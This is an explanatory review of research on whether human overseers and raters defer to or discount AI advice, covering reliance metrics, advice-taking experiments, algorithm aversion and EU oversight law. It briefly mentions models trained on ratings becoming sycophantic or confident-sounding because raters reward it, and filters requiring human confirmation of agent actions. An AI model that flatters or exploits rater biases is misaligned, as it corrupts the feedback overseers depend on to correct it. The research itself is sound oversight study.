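# Will human overseers be vigilant toward AI advice or defer to it?

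## What overseers do with AI advice and how reliance is measured

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of artificial intelligence as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. At least one person, called the overseer or reviewer, has to watch the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. On nearly every item, the overseer must decide how far to believe the AI's output, sometimes with less knowledge of the subject than the AI has.

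Overseers in different jobs receive AI advice, meaning an answer, rating, explanation or recommendation that they may use in reaching their own judgement. A company that trains a language model (a system that generates text) pays raters to compare answers and mark the better one. A rater might see two explanations of a tax rule, plus a second AI model's note about an alleged mistake in one of them. A software engineer who supervises an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) is asked to approve a command that deletes files, and sees the agent's one-line argument that the deletion is safe. Gaube and colleagues give an example of real-time oversight in which a radiologist corrects a report that an AI tool has drafted from a patient's scan before anyone acts on it.

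The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asks in its research agenda *Cognitive Science* whether raters who get help from AI systems tend to ignore it, out of overconfidence, or "follow it slavishly". AISI measures both against what would be optimal given the helping model's accuracy, so answering the question requires working out that optimum first.

Two research traditions suggest opposite answers. Cognitive scientists who study advice find that people discount it and distrust sources that seem unreliable. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, find that operators follow an automated aid's recommendation, or do nothing when it gives no alert, instead of checking the available evidence. They call this automation bias.

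Both traditions also use the word "vigilance", but they mean different things by it. In cognitive science, epistemic vigilance is the mental capacities people use to judge whether a source is competent and honest and whether its message is plausible. In human factors, vigilance means staying alert through a long monitoring task, which "sustained attention" describes more clearly. A person can have either without the other. A radiologist may know which findings the AI tool tends to get wrong and still stop paying attention by the two-hundredth normal scan. An alert rater may believe a false statement because it is fluent. AISI raises the attention problem separately, for auditors who look for rare failures in AI activity that is nearly all fine.

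### Why the answer matters

Raters say which of a model's outputs they prefer, and developers train the model to produce more outputs like those. This rewards whatever raters accept. Random errors would largely cancel over thousands of ratings, but shared habits do not. The model can learn to sound confident if raters tend to approve whatever sounds confident. Raters who reject correct but surprising answers also train it to give fewer of them.

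In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list some of the ways human feedback gets distorted. Irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences, an initial number pulls their estimates toward it, and they stop searching once an option seems good enough. The proposal also notes that models trained on human preferences often give sycophantic answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on research tasks that people find hard to supervise, human approval does not indicate correctness, so training directly on approval is not enough.

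In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), much the same group of researchers, argue more generally that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people prefer, is largely a human problem. It involves people's judgements when developers curate data, models learn from preferences, auditors examine a system and overseers watch it work. The paper names five bottlenecks in this supervision: people's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, they can review only a limited amount of material carefully, they have trouble working out what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot easily verify work beyond their expertise.

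Bias, limited attention and lack of expertise directly affect whether a reviewer believes an AI too much or too little. The paper calls for a research programme, arguing that the cognitive and social properties of these judgements remain "strikingly under-examined".

The engineer approving a deletion is part of a different line of defence. Developers who worry that an agent might act against their wishes can put automated filters around it. AISI expects that any costly action resulting from a filter will eventually need a person's confirmation, and says that person may not know the code under review.

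European law also relies on people to notice errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include certain uses in education and asylum as well as safety components of regulated products. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to detect anomalies, disregard or reverse outputs, and "remain aware" of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The delay was partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

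Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the legislative history does not explain why. Overseers are probably subject to others, including algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use machine advice. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier find this duty oddly placed, because the bias occurs in the organisation that deploys the system, where the provider does not control workload or office routine. The clause also requires only awareness, which is a weak remedy even if overseers mostly defer and over-reliance is the right problem to address. If they mostly discount what the AI recommends, a warning against over-reliance could make their decisions worse.

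### Four outcomes

A reviewer should accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, gives the standard names for the two failures. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The most useful single measure for oversight is the error-catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer judges correctly. When the only choices are to accept or reject, it equals one minus the rate of over-reliance.

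Some experiments ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, which lets researchers classify reliance more precisely. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" only for cases in which a person starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. Keeping the right answer despite wrong advice is correct self-reliance. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, switching is correct AI reliance and refusing to switch is incorrect self-reliance.

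Suppose an AI's draft report misses a bleed. A radiologist who had spotted the bleed and then deletes it from her notes has deferred to the AI. A radiologist who never saw it and signs the draft has also accepted wrong advice, but he may have lacked the skill or time to find it. The broad definition of over-reliance counts both cases, while the narrow one counts only the first. Two studies using different definitions can therefore report very different rates of over-reliance even if people behaved the same way in both.

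*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes measures of whether reliance was wise from descriptive measures, which only show how much people rely on AI. One descriptive measure is the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's.

### Weight of advice

Where answers are numbers, researchers can measure partial reliance. In the usual experiment a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's independent estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance the person moves:

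$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The weight a person gives to advice is the fraction of the distance they move from their first estimate toward the advice. Someone who first estimates 40, is advised 60 and settles on 46 has moved 6 of a possible 20, which is a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Experiments on advice from other people typically find average weights of around 0.3.

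Whether 0.3 is too low depends on who is more accurate. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out the best weight for two estimates that are independent and unbiased, meaning that neither errs systematically high or low. Error variance is the average squared distance of such estimates from the truth. Write *w* for the weight on the AI's advice. The expected squared error of the final estimate is then

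$$(1-w)^2 \times \text{human error variance} + w^2 \times \text{AI error variance}$$

and the weight that makes this smallest is

$$w^{*} = \frac{\text{human error variance}}{\text{human error variance} + \text{AI error variance}}$$

(Bednarik and Schultze write the formula for the weight on one's own estimate, which is one minus the weight on the advice.) If a reviewer has an error variance of 100 and an AI has 25, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 100/125, or 0.8, which gives an expected squared error of 20. A weight of 0.3 gives 51.25, and full deference gives 25, so this reviewer would do far better to copy the AI than to move three-tenths of the way toward it. Any weight between 0.6 and 1 does slightly better than copying.

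If the variances are swapped, so that the person is the better estimator, the best weight on the advice is 0.2. A weight of 0.3 raises the error only slightly, from 20 to 21.25, while full deference raises it to 100. An experimenter who measures a weight of 0.3 can therefore infer little about egocentric discounting, the habit of giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, without also knowing how accurate both parties were.

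People do not know these variances either. Bednarik and Schultze model a person who misjudges the ratio between them. In the original example, where the AI's error variance is a quarter of the reviewer's, a reviewer who overrates her own relative accuracy threefold would put a weight of 0.57 on the advice, and her expected squared error would be 26.5, slightly worse than if she copied the AI. She would have to overrate herself about ninefold for this misjudgment alone to lower the weight to 0.3.

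The best weight on the AI's advice depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 in the original example, the reviewer's estimate would add nothing, and the best weight on the AI would be 1. People and models that learned from the same sources may well make the same mistakes.

The measure also requires a first estimate, which an engineer approving a command never makes, and it doesn't suit approvals, which can't be partial. Averages can also mislead. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from everyone moving a little toward the advice, or from three in ten people adopting it entirely and the rest ignoring it. Bednarik and Schultze cite earlier experiments in which people picked one of the two estimates in close to half of cases and averaged the two in about a fifth.

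### When both failures occur together

A reviewer can over-rely and under-rely on an AI in the same session. Suppose the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 items, and the reviewer corrects 20 of the 100 errors but wrongly overturns 30 of the correct answers. She has accepted 95% of the outputs and missed 80% of the errors, which looks like deference. Yet 30 of her 50 interventions were mistakes, so someone who saw only the interventions would call her too suspicious. Together, her interventions lowered accuracy from 90% to 89%.

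Accuracy alone would not reveal any of this. The table compares her with three other reviewers of the same 1,000 outputs.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected (of 100) | Right answers overturned (of 900) | Outputs accepted | Final accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% | undefined |
| The reviewer above | 20 | 30 | 95% | 89% | 1.0 |
| More discerning | 60 | 70 | 87% | 89% | 1.7 |
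| More suspicious | 60 | 207 | 73% | 75% | 1.0 |

The person who never checks the AI's advice gets the best score. That person lets through 80 errors, while a discerning reviewer with the same accuracy lets through 40.

The last column comes from signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse tasks in which people look for something that may or may not be there. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI-assisted work. Let *H* be the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *FA*, for false alarms, the share of right answers she changes. Then

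$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects; a lower value means a readier rejection. The suspicious reviewer in the table has the same *d′* as the first and a lower *c*. He catches three times as many errors simply because he objects to more of everything, and the price is 207 right answers. A test that scores only the errors caught would reward him for it, as the paper warns.

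*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related criticism that studies of AI-assisted decisions usually report accuracy and agreement with the AI, but neither measure shows whether a design has moved people's threshold for accepting evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models in the overseer's role, notes that a judge's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling cases apart or because it has become more suspicious, and that these two causes call for opposite changes in design.

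Accuracy treats a missed error and a wrongful override as equally bad, but one may do more harm than the other. If they are equally bad, the first reviewer does slightly more harm than good. If a missed error is more than one and a half times as bad, she does more good than harm. The relative harm also changes how often a reviewer should override. When one output in ten is wrong and both mistakes are equally bad, a reviewer should reject an output only if the evidence is at least nine times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one. Under the usual assumption of two normal curves of equal spread, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.0 who followed that rule on 1,000 outputs would correct about 4 of the 100 errors and overturn about 3 of the 900 right answers, for a final accuracy of 90.1%. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrongful override, the same reviewer should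 correct about 73 of the errors and overturn about 313 of the right answers. A 20% catch rate would therefore be too high when the two mistakes are equally bad and much too low when a missed error is ten times as bad.

Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe effective oversight. For error detection, the overseer must identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires people to intervene on bad outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that person and AI together outperform either alone. The radiologist's hospital may want synergy, while the engineer's employer might accept many needless refusals to avoid one catastrophic deletion.

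All of these measures require someone to know which outputs were wrong. Experimenters can arrange that by planting errors or using questions with settled answers, but this is often impossible in workplaces. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to make Article 14's awareness duty hard to enforce, because for many oversight decisions it is difficult or impossible to identify the outcome an unbiased overseer would have reached.

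## The case for vigilance from research on human advice

Cognitive scientists who expect people to resist bad advice start by asking how human communication survived over the course of evolution, given how easy it is to mislead someone. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, point out that relying on other people's competence would usually benefit us, even if we did it blindly, because others are wrong about as often as we are and know things that we don't. The greater danger is that their interests may differ from ours. A speaker who wants to change what someone thinks or does gains most by saying whatever has that effect, true or false. If listeners believed everything, speakers would mislead them whenever they benefited from doing so, and listeners would stop listening because it harmed them.

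People have not stopped communicating, so Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners calibrate their trust well enough for both speakers and listeners to gain on average. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber 2013), a later reply to a critic, argues that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. Something similar could be true of a language model trained on ratings, since the ratings discourage falsehoods only when raters catch them.

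Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to the way we walk down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to walk into us, but we also track where they are heading, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone looks absent-minded or aggressive. Vigilance in this sense doesn't require constant suspicion. The evolutionary argument shows at most that vigilance works well enough against human speakers to make conversation worthwhile. We need experiments to find out how well it works in a particular case.

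### How people check a source and a message

A good informant has to know the truth and intend to share it. Both can vary with the situation. An expert on Japanese prints, for example, deserves less trust when she is selling one. Adjusting trust to each situation takes effort, so people often fall back on general impressions, some of which they form very quickly. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which people rated the trustworthiness of strangers' faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. Those ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit.

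People also check the content of a message. To understand a sentence, a listener has to recall some of what she already knows about the subject, so she tends to notice contradictions with little extra effort. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Almost nobody qualifies that young. If you don't trust Lucy, you will ignore her, and if you were only guessing that Gil is a doctor, you will change your mind. If you were sure about Gil and you trust Lucy, you have to stop and decide which belief to give up.

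A speaker who expects not to be believed can offer reasons, and a listener can assess those reasons without trusting the speaker. On this theory, a reviewer who doubts an AI's unexplained answer might still accept it after reading a good explanation, and should be less persuaded by a bad one.

Children start checking what people tell them at an early age. Sperber and colleagues report that 16-month-olds notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and that two-year-olds often try to correct statements they believe are false. By three, children prefer informants who have been accurate before. Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* that three-year-olds also preferred the word of a benevolent speaker to that of a malevolent one. Children did not understand that what a known liar told them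 was false until about the age of four.

Adults take motives into account too, though the effect can be small. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Watson and Morgan in which two players each had two seconds to view an image and work out the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles. One player had easier images with the same answers. The other made a guess, then saw either a number the first player had chosen to send as advice or the first player's own answer, presented as "spied". On average, people moved 0.34 of the way toward advice and 0.37 of the way toward spied answers. A spied answer isn't given to mislead anyone, so fear of deception explains only a small part of why these players didn't move further toward the advice.

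Oktar and colleagues have turned vigilance toward motives into a formal model, which Wu and colleagues use as a benchmark. The listener assumes that a speaker chooses what to recommend by weighing two rewards:

$$\text{joint reward} = \lambda \times \text{listener's reward} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{speaker's reward}$$

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 to 1. A broker with a λ of 0 recommends whichever fund pays the highest commission, so the client learns nothing from his recommendation about whether the fund is good for her. A broker with a λ near 1 would recommend the fund only if he thought it was good for her, so his recommendation is evidence that it is.

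Mercier (2017) applies the argument to whole societies in *How Gullible Are We?*, disputing a tradition from ancient Greece to Marxism that portrays people as far too gullible. According to a description of his book *Not Born Yesterday* on a Social Science Research Council site, nearly all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers fail.

Companies keep paying for advertising, which seems to count against the view that people are vigilant. Mercier answers that many products are virtually identical, so a buyer loses nothing by following a slight nudge, and an advert can pay for itself without persuading anyone. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts this but objects that it leaves an obvious opening for manipulation. Raters have the same weakness when two answers look equally good to them, since a confident tone might then decide which one they pick.

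### What a reliable source should do to a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a benchmark for how far a listener should move. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *r*, whichever answer is true. If the listener gave a claim probability *p* before the source asserted it, her new belief should be

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

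A source that is right 80% of the time should move a listener with no view of her own from 50% to 80%. If she thought the claim only 10% likely, it should move her to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. She is then correct to think the claim is probably false, even though she knows the source is usually right and an onlooker might think her stubborn.

In practice she will also be unsure how reliable the source is, so an implausible claim will lower her estimate of its reliability. Say she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the source is an expert, who is right 95% of the time, and a one-third chance that it is guessing and right half the time. On average it is still right 80% of the time. If she considers a claim 10% likely, she should expect an expert to assert it 14% of the time and a guesser to assert it half the time. Hearing the claim raises her belief in it to 31%, but lowers the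 probability that the source is an expert from 67% to 36%. The next time the source makes a claim on which she has no view, she will be 66% confident in it instead of 80%.

Agreement raises trust. If the source had asserted something she already thought 90% likely, she would have raised her probability that it was an expert to 77%. So a reviewer who is wrong about a subject will rationally trust an AI less when it is right about that subject and more when it repeats her mistake.

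### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of the evidence on how people use advice comes from a task called the judge-advisor system. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to estimate the dates of 15 historical events. After answering all 15, the students saw each question again with their first estimate and an adviser's estimate, which the computer drew at random from 50 earlier estimates. They then gave a final estimate. They earned a bonus for accuracy and never saw the correct answers.

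One sample question asked when the Suez Canal opened. The first estimate was 1905 and the adviser's was 1830. A student who then settled on 1885 would have moved 20 of a possible 75 years, a weight of advice of 0.27, which was also the average in the study. (The canal opened in 1869.)

The advisers were at least as accurate as the students. Working back from the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best average weight on the advice would have been 0.44, so the students gave it too little. Their average error still fell from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to the weight on every question would have cut the remaining error by only another 3% to 6%.

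The students were also selective about which advice they used. The better-informed half gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33. In a second study, better-informed participants gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate and 0.17 to advice far from it. In a third, Yaniv had half of the advice point toward the truth and half away from it. Better-informed participants gave the helpful advice a weight of about 0.31 and the misleading advice about 0.23, although they had no feedback. This is good evidence that people check the content of advice against what they know. It also suggests that the check is weak, because they still moved almost a quarter of the way toward the misleading advice.

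*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had earlier examined how advisers gain and lose a reputation. Participants gave advice less weight than their own opinions and quickly formed views of the advisers. A good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. Yaniv reports in his later paper that the participants distinguished good advice from poor but discounted both.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which they describe as the first analysis to quantify how much people take advice. The average weight of advice was 0.39, somewhat above the 0.3 that researchers usually quote. They found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower. The usual scoring also inflates the average slightly, because researchers typically count people who move away from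 the advice as having ignored it.

What people heard about the adviser mattered most. The average weight they gave the advice was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Correcting for missing studies lowers these averages to 0.29, 0.36 and 0.41. Bailey and colleagues find a difference between poor and neutral advisers in their statistical model, but treat the two weights as the same in their discussion. Even when the description suggested poor advice, people were far from ignoring it.

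People also gave advice more weight on subjective or uncertain questions, such as forecasts of share prices. When the adviser was described neutrally, they moved 55% of the way toward the advice on these questions and 35% on questions with one correct answer. Participants' age, gender and cultural individualism made no difference, though few of the studies included children or old people.

Responses to advice vary a good deal around these averages. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies and distinguished between ignoring the advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies people more often ignored the advice. People seldom adopted it outright. This counts against the idea that people simply defer, at least when they have already committed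 to an answer. But Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people use others' opinions with little bias when they have not yet formed their own, and many reviewers read the AI's answer before forming an opinion.

Bailey and colleagues compare their average weight on advice with 0.5, but that is the right weight only if the adviser and the person advised are equally accurate, as the thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, avoid this problem by calculating the best possible decision on every trial. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, said how confident they were, and then saw the judgement and confidence of an artificial adviser. Some of the seven advisers were more accurate than the participant and others less, and some were overconfident and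 others underconfident. Participants gave better advisers more weight, and this improved their accuracy.

But participants still gave too much weight to their own judgement, and the losses were worst with the best advisers. In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants about each adviser's strengths and their own, and the errors persisted. This counts against the strongest version of the vigilance case, which holds that people discount advice only because they lack information about its source.

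### Why people discount advice

Yaniv proposes that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's. People who know more can recall more support for their first answer, which would explain why they discount advice more.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested whether people favour their own opinions because they remember the reasons for them. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw their answers again beside another person's and could revise them. On one or two questions, the researchers presented the participant's own first answer as the advice and labelled a different number as the participant's own. Across four experiments, between 68% and 84% of participants reported noticing nothing. If remembered reasons explained the preference,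 these participants should have moved most of the way to the supposed advice. In the second experiment they gave it an average weight of 0.26, only a little more than the 0.20 they gave to real advice.

Participants might have been inventing reasons on the spot for whatever they took to be their own view. Trouche and colleagues therefore asked another group to answer as quickly as possible, and this group discounted the advice just as heavily. But the time pressure was mild. The hurried group took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for an unhurried group, so they still had time to think of a reason.

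Anchoring may also explain why people discount advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* says that people stay too close to their first estimate and so think too little about the advice. Trouche and colleagues object that anchoring usually wears off quickly, whereas people discount advice even when they do several other tasks after making their first estimate. This objection isn't decisive, because the standard experiment shows the first estimate on the screen again, which could renew the anchoring.

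Overconfidence clearly plays some part in why people discount advice, and a little would be enough to produce the average weight in the meta-analysis. By the formula for the best weight, a person who believed an equally good adviser's error variance was 1.6 times her own would give the advice that average weight, 0.39. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* finds that confidence in one's first answer and low trust in the advice together predict how much people discount it. But Trouche and colleagues cite work by Soll and Mannes in which people overrated their own ability and still discounted advice too much after the researchers accounted for this.

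Trouche and colleagues conclude that people have an evolved bias, which they call vigilant conservatism, against messages that conflict with what they already think, and that trust or a good argument can overcome it. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the same thesis, similarly defends discounting on the grounds that it loses participants a little money in the laboratory, while too much trust can be very harmful outside it. This argument would make discounting part of epistemic vigilance, but the evidence for that is mostly that other explanations fall short. The players who moved only 0.37 of the way toward a spied answer had no reason to fear deception, and neither did Zonca and colleagues' participants, whose advisers had no stated motives. A crude, built-in bias could explain these results, and so could a failure to combine information well. The difference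 matters for someone overseeing an AI, because a general bias toward her own opinion would make her reject good and bad advice alike, whereas vigilance should help her tell them apart.

### Do people believe by default?

Some psychologists think people start by believing what they are told. In the early 1990s Daniel Gilbert and colleagues told participants that they would be learning words in Hopi, a Native American language. As Sperber and colleagues recount the experiment, participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Sometimes the experimenters distracted them during the signal. As Gilbert had predicted, participants later tended to remember false statements as true when they had been distracted. His explanation was that people accept a statement as they understand it, and need further effort to reject it.

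Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing followed from learning that a Monishna was not a star, so participants had no reason to spend effort on it. They cite later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, which used a similar procedure and found that automatic acceptance disappeared when it would matter if the statements were false, as with "Patrick is a good father".

This reply saves the theory but makes it less useful for oversight. A rater halfway through several hundred answers about tax rules in a country she has never visited is much closer to Gilbert's participants than to Hasson's, because she is busy and nothing in her life depends on whether the answers are true. The reply therefore implies that she will keep her checking to a minimum.

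The communication researcher Timothy Levine makes a related claim about honesty in his truth-default theory. He argues that people ordinarily assume others are telling the truth and don't consider deception until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, an inconsistency or a tip from someone else. He considers this sensible because most of what people say is honest. The evidence on lie detection is consistent with his theory. Sperber and colleagues themselves report that people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training and even when the liar is three years old.

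They argue against theories of default trust that a person who checks only when circumstances call for it must be able to recognise those circumstances, which already requires vigilance. They suggest that people respond to every message by working out what would follow if it were true and, at the same time, assessing whether to trust it. They also allow that understanding a message may make people more inclined to accept it, which would be reasonable if most messages are honest.

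With that concession, the two sides agree on most of what matters here. Both expect people to accept a message that raises no doubts, and to become more critical when they learn that the speaker has been wrong or has something to gain. So both expect a reviewer to accept a plausible error from an AI she has no reason to distrust. They disagree about how much people check in the background, and therefore about how faint a warning sign people will notice. Whether a language model's errors come with any of the signs people look for is a separate question.

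### What to expect from a reviewer who has been warned

The vigilance position predicts that a reviewer whose employer tells her that the AI she is checking is unreliable will give its output less weight and reject more of what conflicts with her own beliefs. By Bayes' rule, if wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, she should accept a claim from an AI that is right 80% of the time whenever she would have given the claim more than a 20% chance of being true on her own. If she learns that the AI is right only 60% of the time, that threshold rises to 40%.

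The warning should therefore change her verdict only on outputs that she would have judged 20% to 40% likely to be correct on her own. Some of these will be errors, and others will be correct answers that surprised her. If an error already looked 90% likely to be correct, she will accept it with or without the warning, because her confidence in it is 97% without the warning and 93% with it.

The experiments suggest that a real reviewer would react less than this to a low rating of the source, because participants moved 32% of the way toward advice they had reason to think was poor. If she does come to distrust the AI, Yaniv and Kleinberger's results imply that she will be slow to trust it again, even after its developer has fixed the fault.

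A warning could also lead her to check the AI's answers more closely. In signal detection terms, simply trusting the AI less lowers her criterion, so she catches more errors but also overturns more correct answers. Closer checking can raise her sensitivity, but only on subjects she knows well enough to check. Telling her which subjects the AI gets wrong should help more than giving her an overall error rate, since she can then direct her doubts to the right outputs. Even then, she may not use the information well. Zonca and colleagues' participants knew their advisers' general strengths and weaknesses but often failed to apply that knowledge to individual judgements.

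## Whether people discount advice from machines

Most of the advisers in these experiments were people, and a reviewer might treat a machine differently. It earns no commission, so she has less reason to suspect its motives, but she may also think it misses things a person would notice. Psychologists have found evidence of both algorithm appreciation, a preference for a machine's advice over a person's, and its opposite, algorithm aversion.

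### Aversion and appreciation

In this research, an algorithm is any formula or rule that turns data into a forecast. Algorithms usually forecast better than people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. People often choose the human forecast anyway, and the paper examines why.

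In their first study, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and forecast how well real applicants had gone on to do, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Most participants began with 15 practice applicants and learned the true result for each. Some saw only the model's forecasts, some only made their own, and some did both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

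People who had watched the model perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. The pattern held across five studies, including one in which the forecaster was another participant.

Participants who saw only the model's errors had some excuse for abandoning it, since they had learned that it was imperfect but nothing about their own forecasts. Those who saw both sets of forecasts did not have this excuse. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They compare this to a driver who forgives her own bad choice of route but stops trusting her GPS when it makes the same one.

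*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to show the opposite. Participants estimated numbers, such as how popular a song would become, and then received advice. They gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

Two differences between the studies help reconcile these results. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues had suggested that people may be willing to trust an algorithm until they see it err. Also, participants in most of Dietvorst's studies chose between the model and themselves, while most of Logg's participants received advice from either a machine or a stranger. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. So people can prefer a machine's advice to another person's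 and still prefer their own opinion to both.

In Logg's last experiment, people who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

The type of task also matters. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and did not think the decision had to account for an individual's circumstances. If either condition failed, they tended to prefer a human. People are therefore more comfortable with an AI that looks for fraud than with one that acts as a therapist.

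An overseer is more like Dietvorst's participants than Logg's. Her job is to look for the AI's mistakes, so she will see some, and she has her own opinion to use instead. She may also be an expert. All of this suggests that she will be averse to the AI's advice. But she can usually edit what the AI produces, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A radiologist who can correct an AI's draft report may therefore be more willing to use it than one who must accept or reject it whole.

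### Under-response in a fact-checking experiment

Choosing between oneself and a model for ten forecasts in a row only roughly resembles what a reviewer does. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment much closer to rating. In it, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. For each statement, they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then used a slider to give their own estimate. Afterwards they saw the right answer next to both estimates.

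The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated its probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. They told participants about the calibration and tested whether they understood it. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct verdict and a chance at another $20 that depended on how accurate their probabilities were. Participants spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement and reported using an outside source for 64% of the statements, so most of them seem to have tried.

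Participants got 73.5% of their verdicts right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. But the gap between participants and the AI varied widely between statements. When the AI was undecided, at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, whereas copying it would have been no better than chance. They did worse than the AI when it was confident.

This second result is how Agarwal and colleagues infer that people used the AI too little. Suppose the AI says there is an 80% chance that a statement is true. A person who always answers "true" to such statements will be right 80% of the time. Someone who combines the AI's assessment properly with what she knows should do at least as well, because she can always go along with the AI when she has nothing to add. If people who see the AI's assessment are right less than 80% of the time, they must be overruling it when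 they shouldn't. In symbols, let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true and *V(x)* the share of such statements that people judge correctly. People under-respond to the AI wherever

$$V(x) < \max(x,\ 1-x)$$

Participants were right slightly less often than they would have been by following the AI whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%. In a second stage of the experiment, for instance, those who saw an AI probability of 81% were right 78% of the time. Discounting the AI's advice could cause this shortfall, but so could careless answers, and we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is correct.

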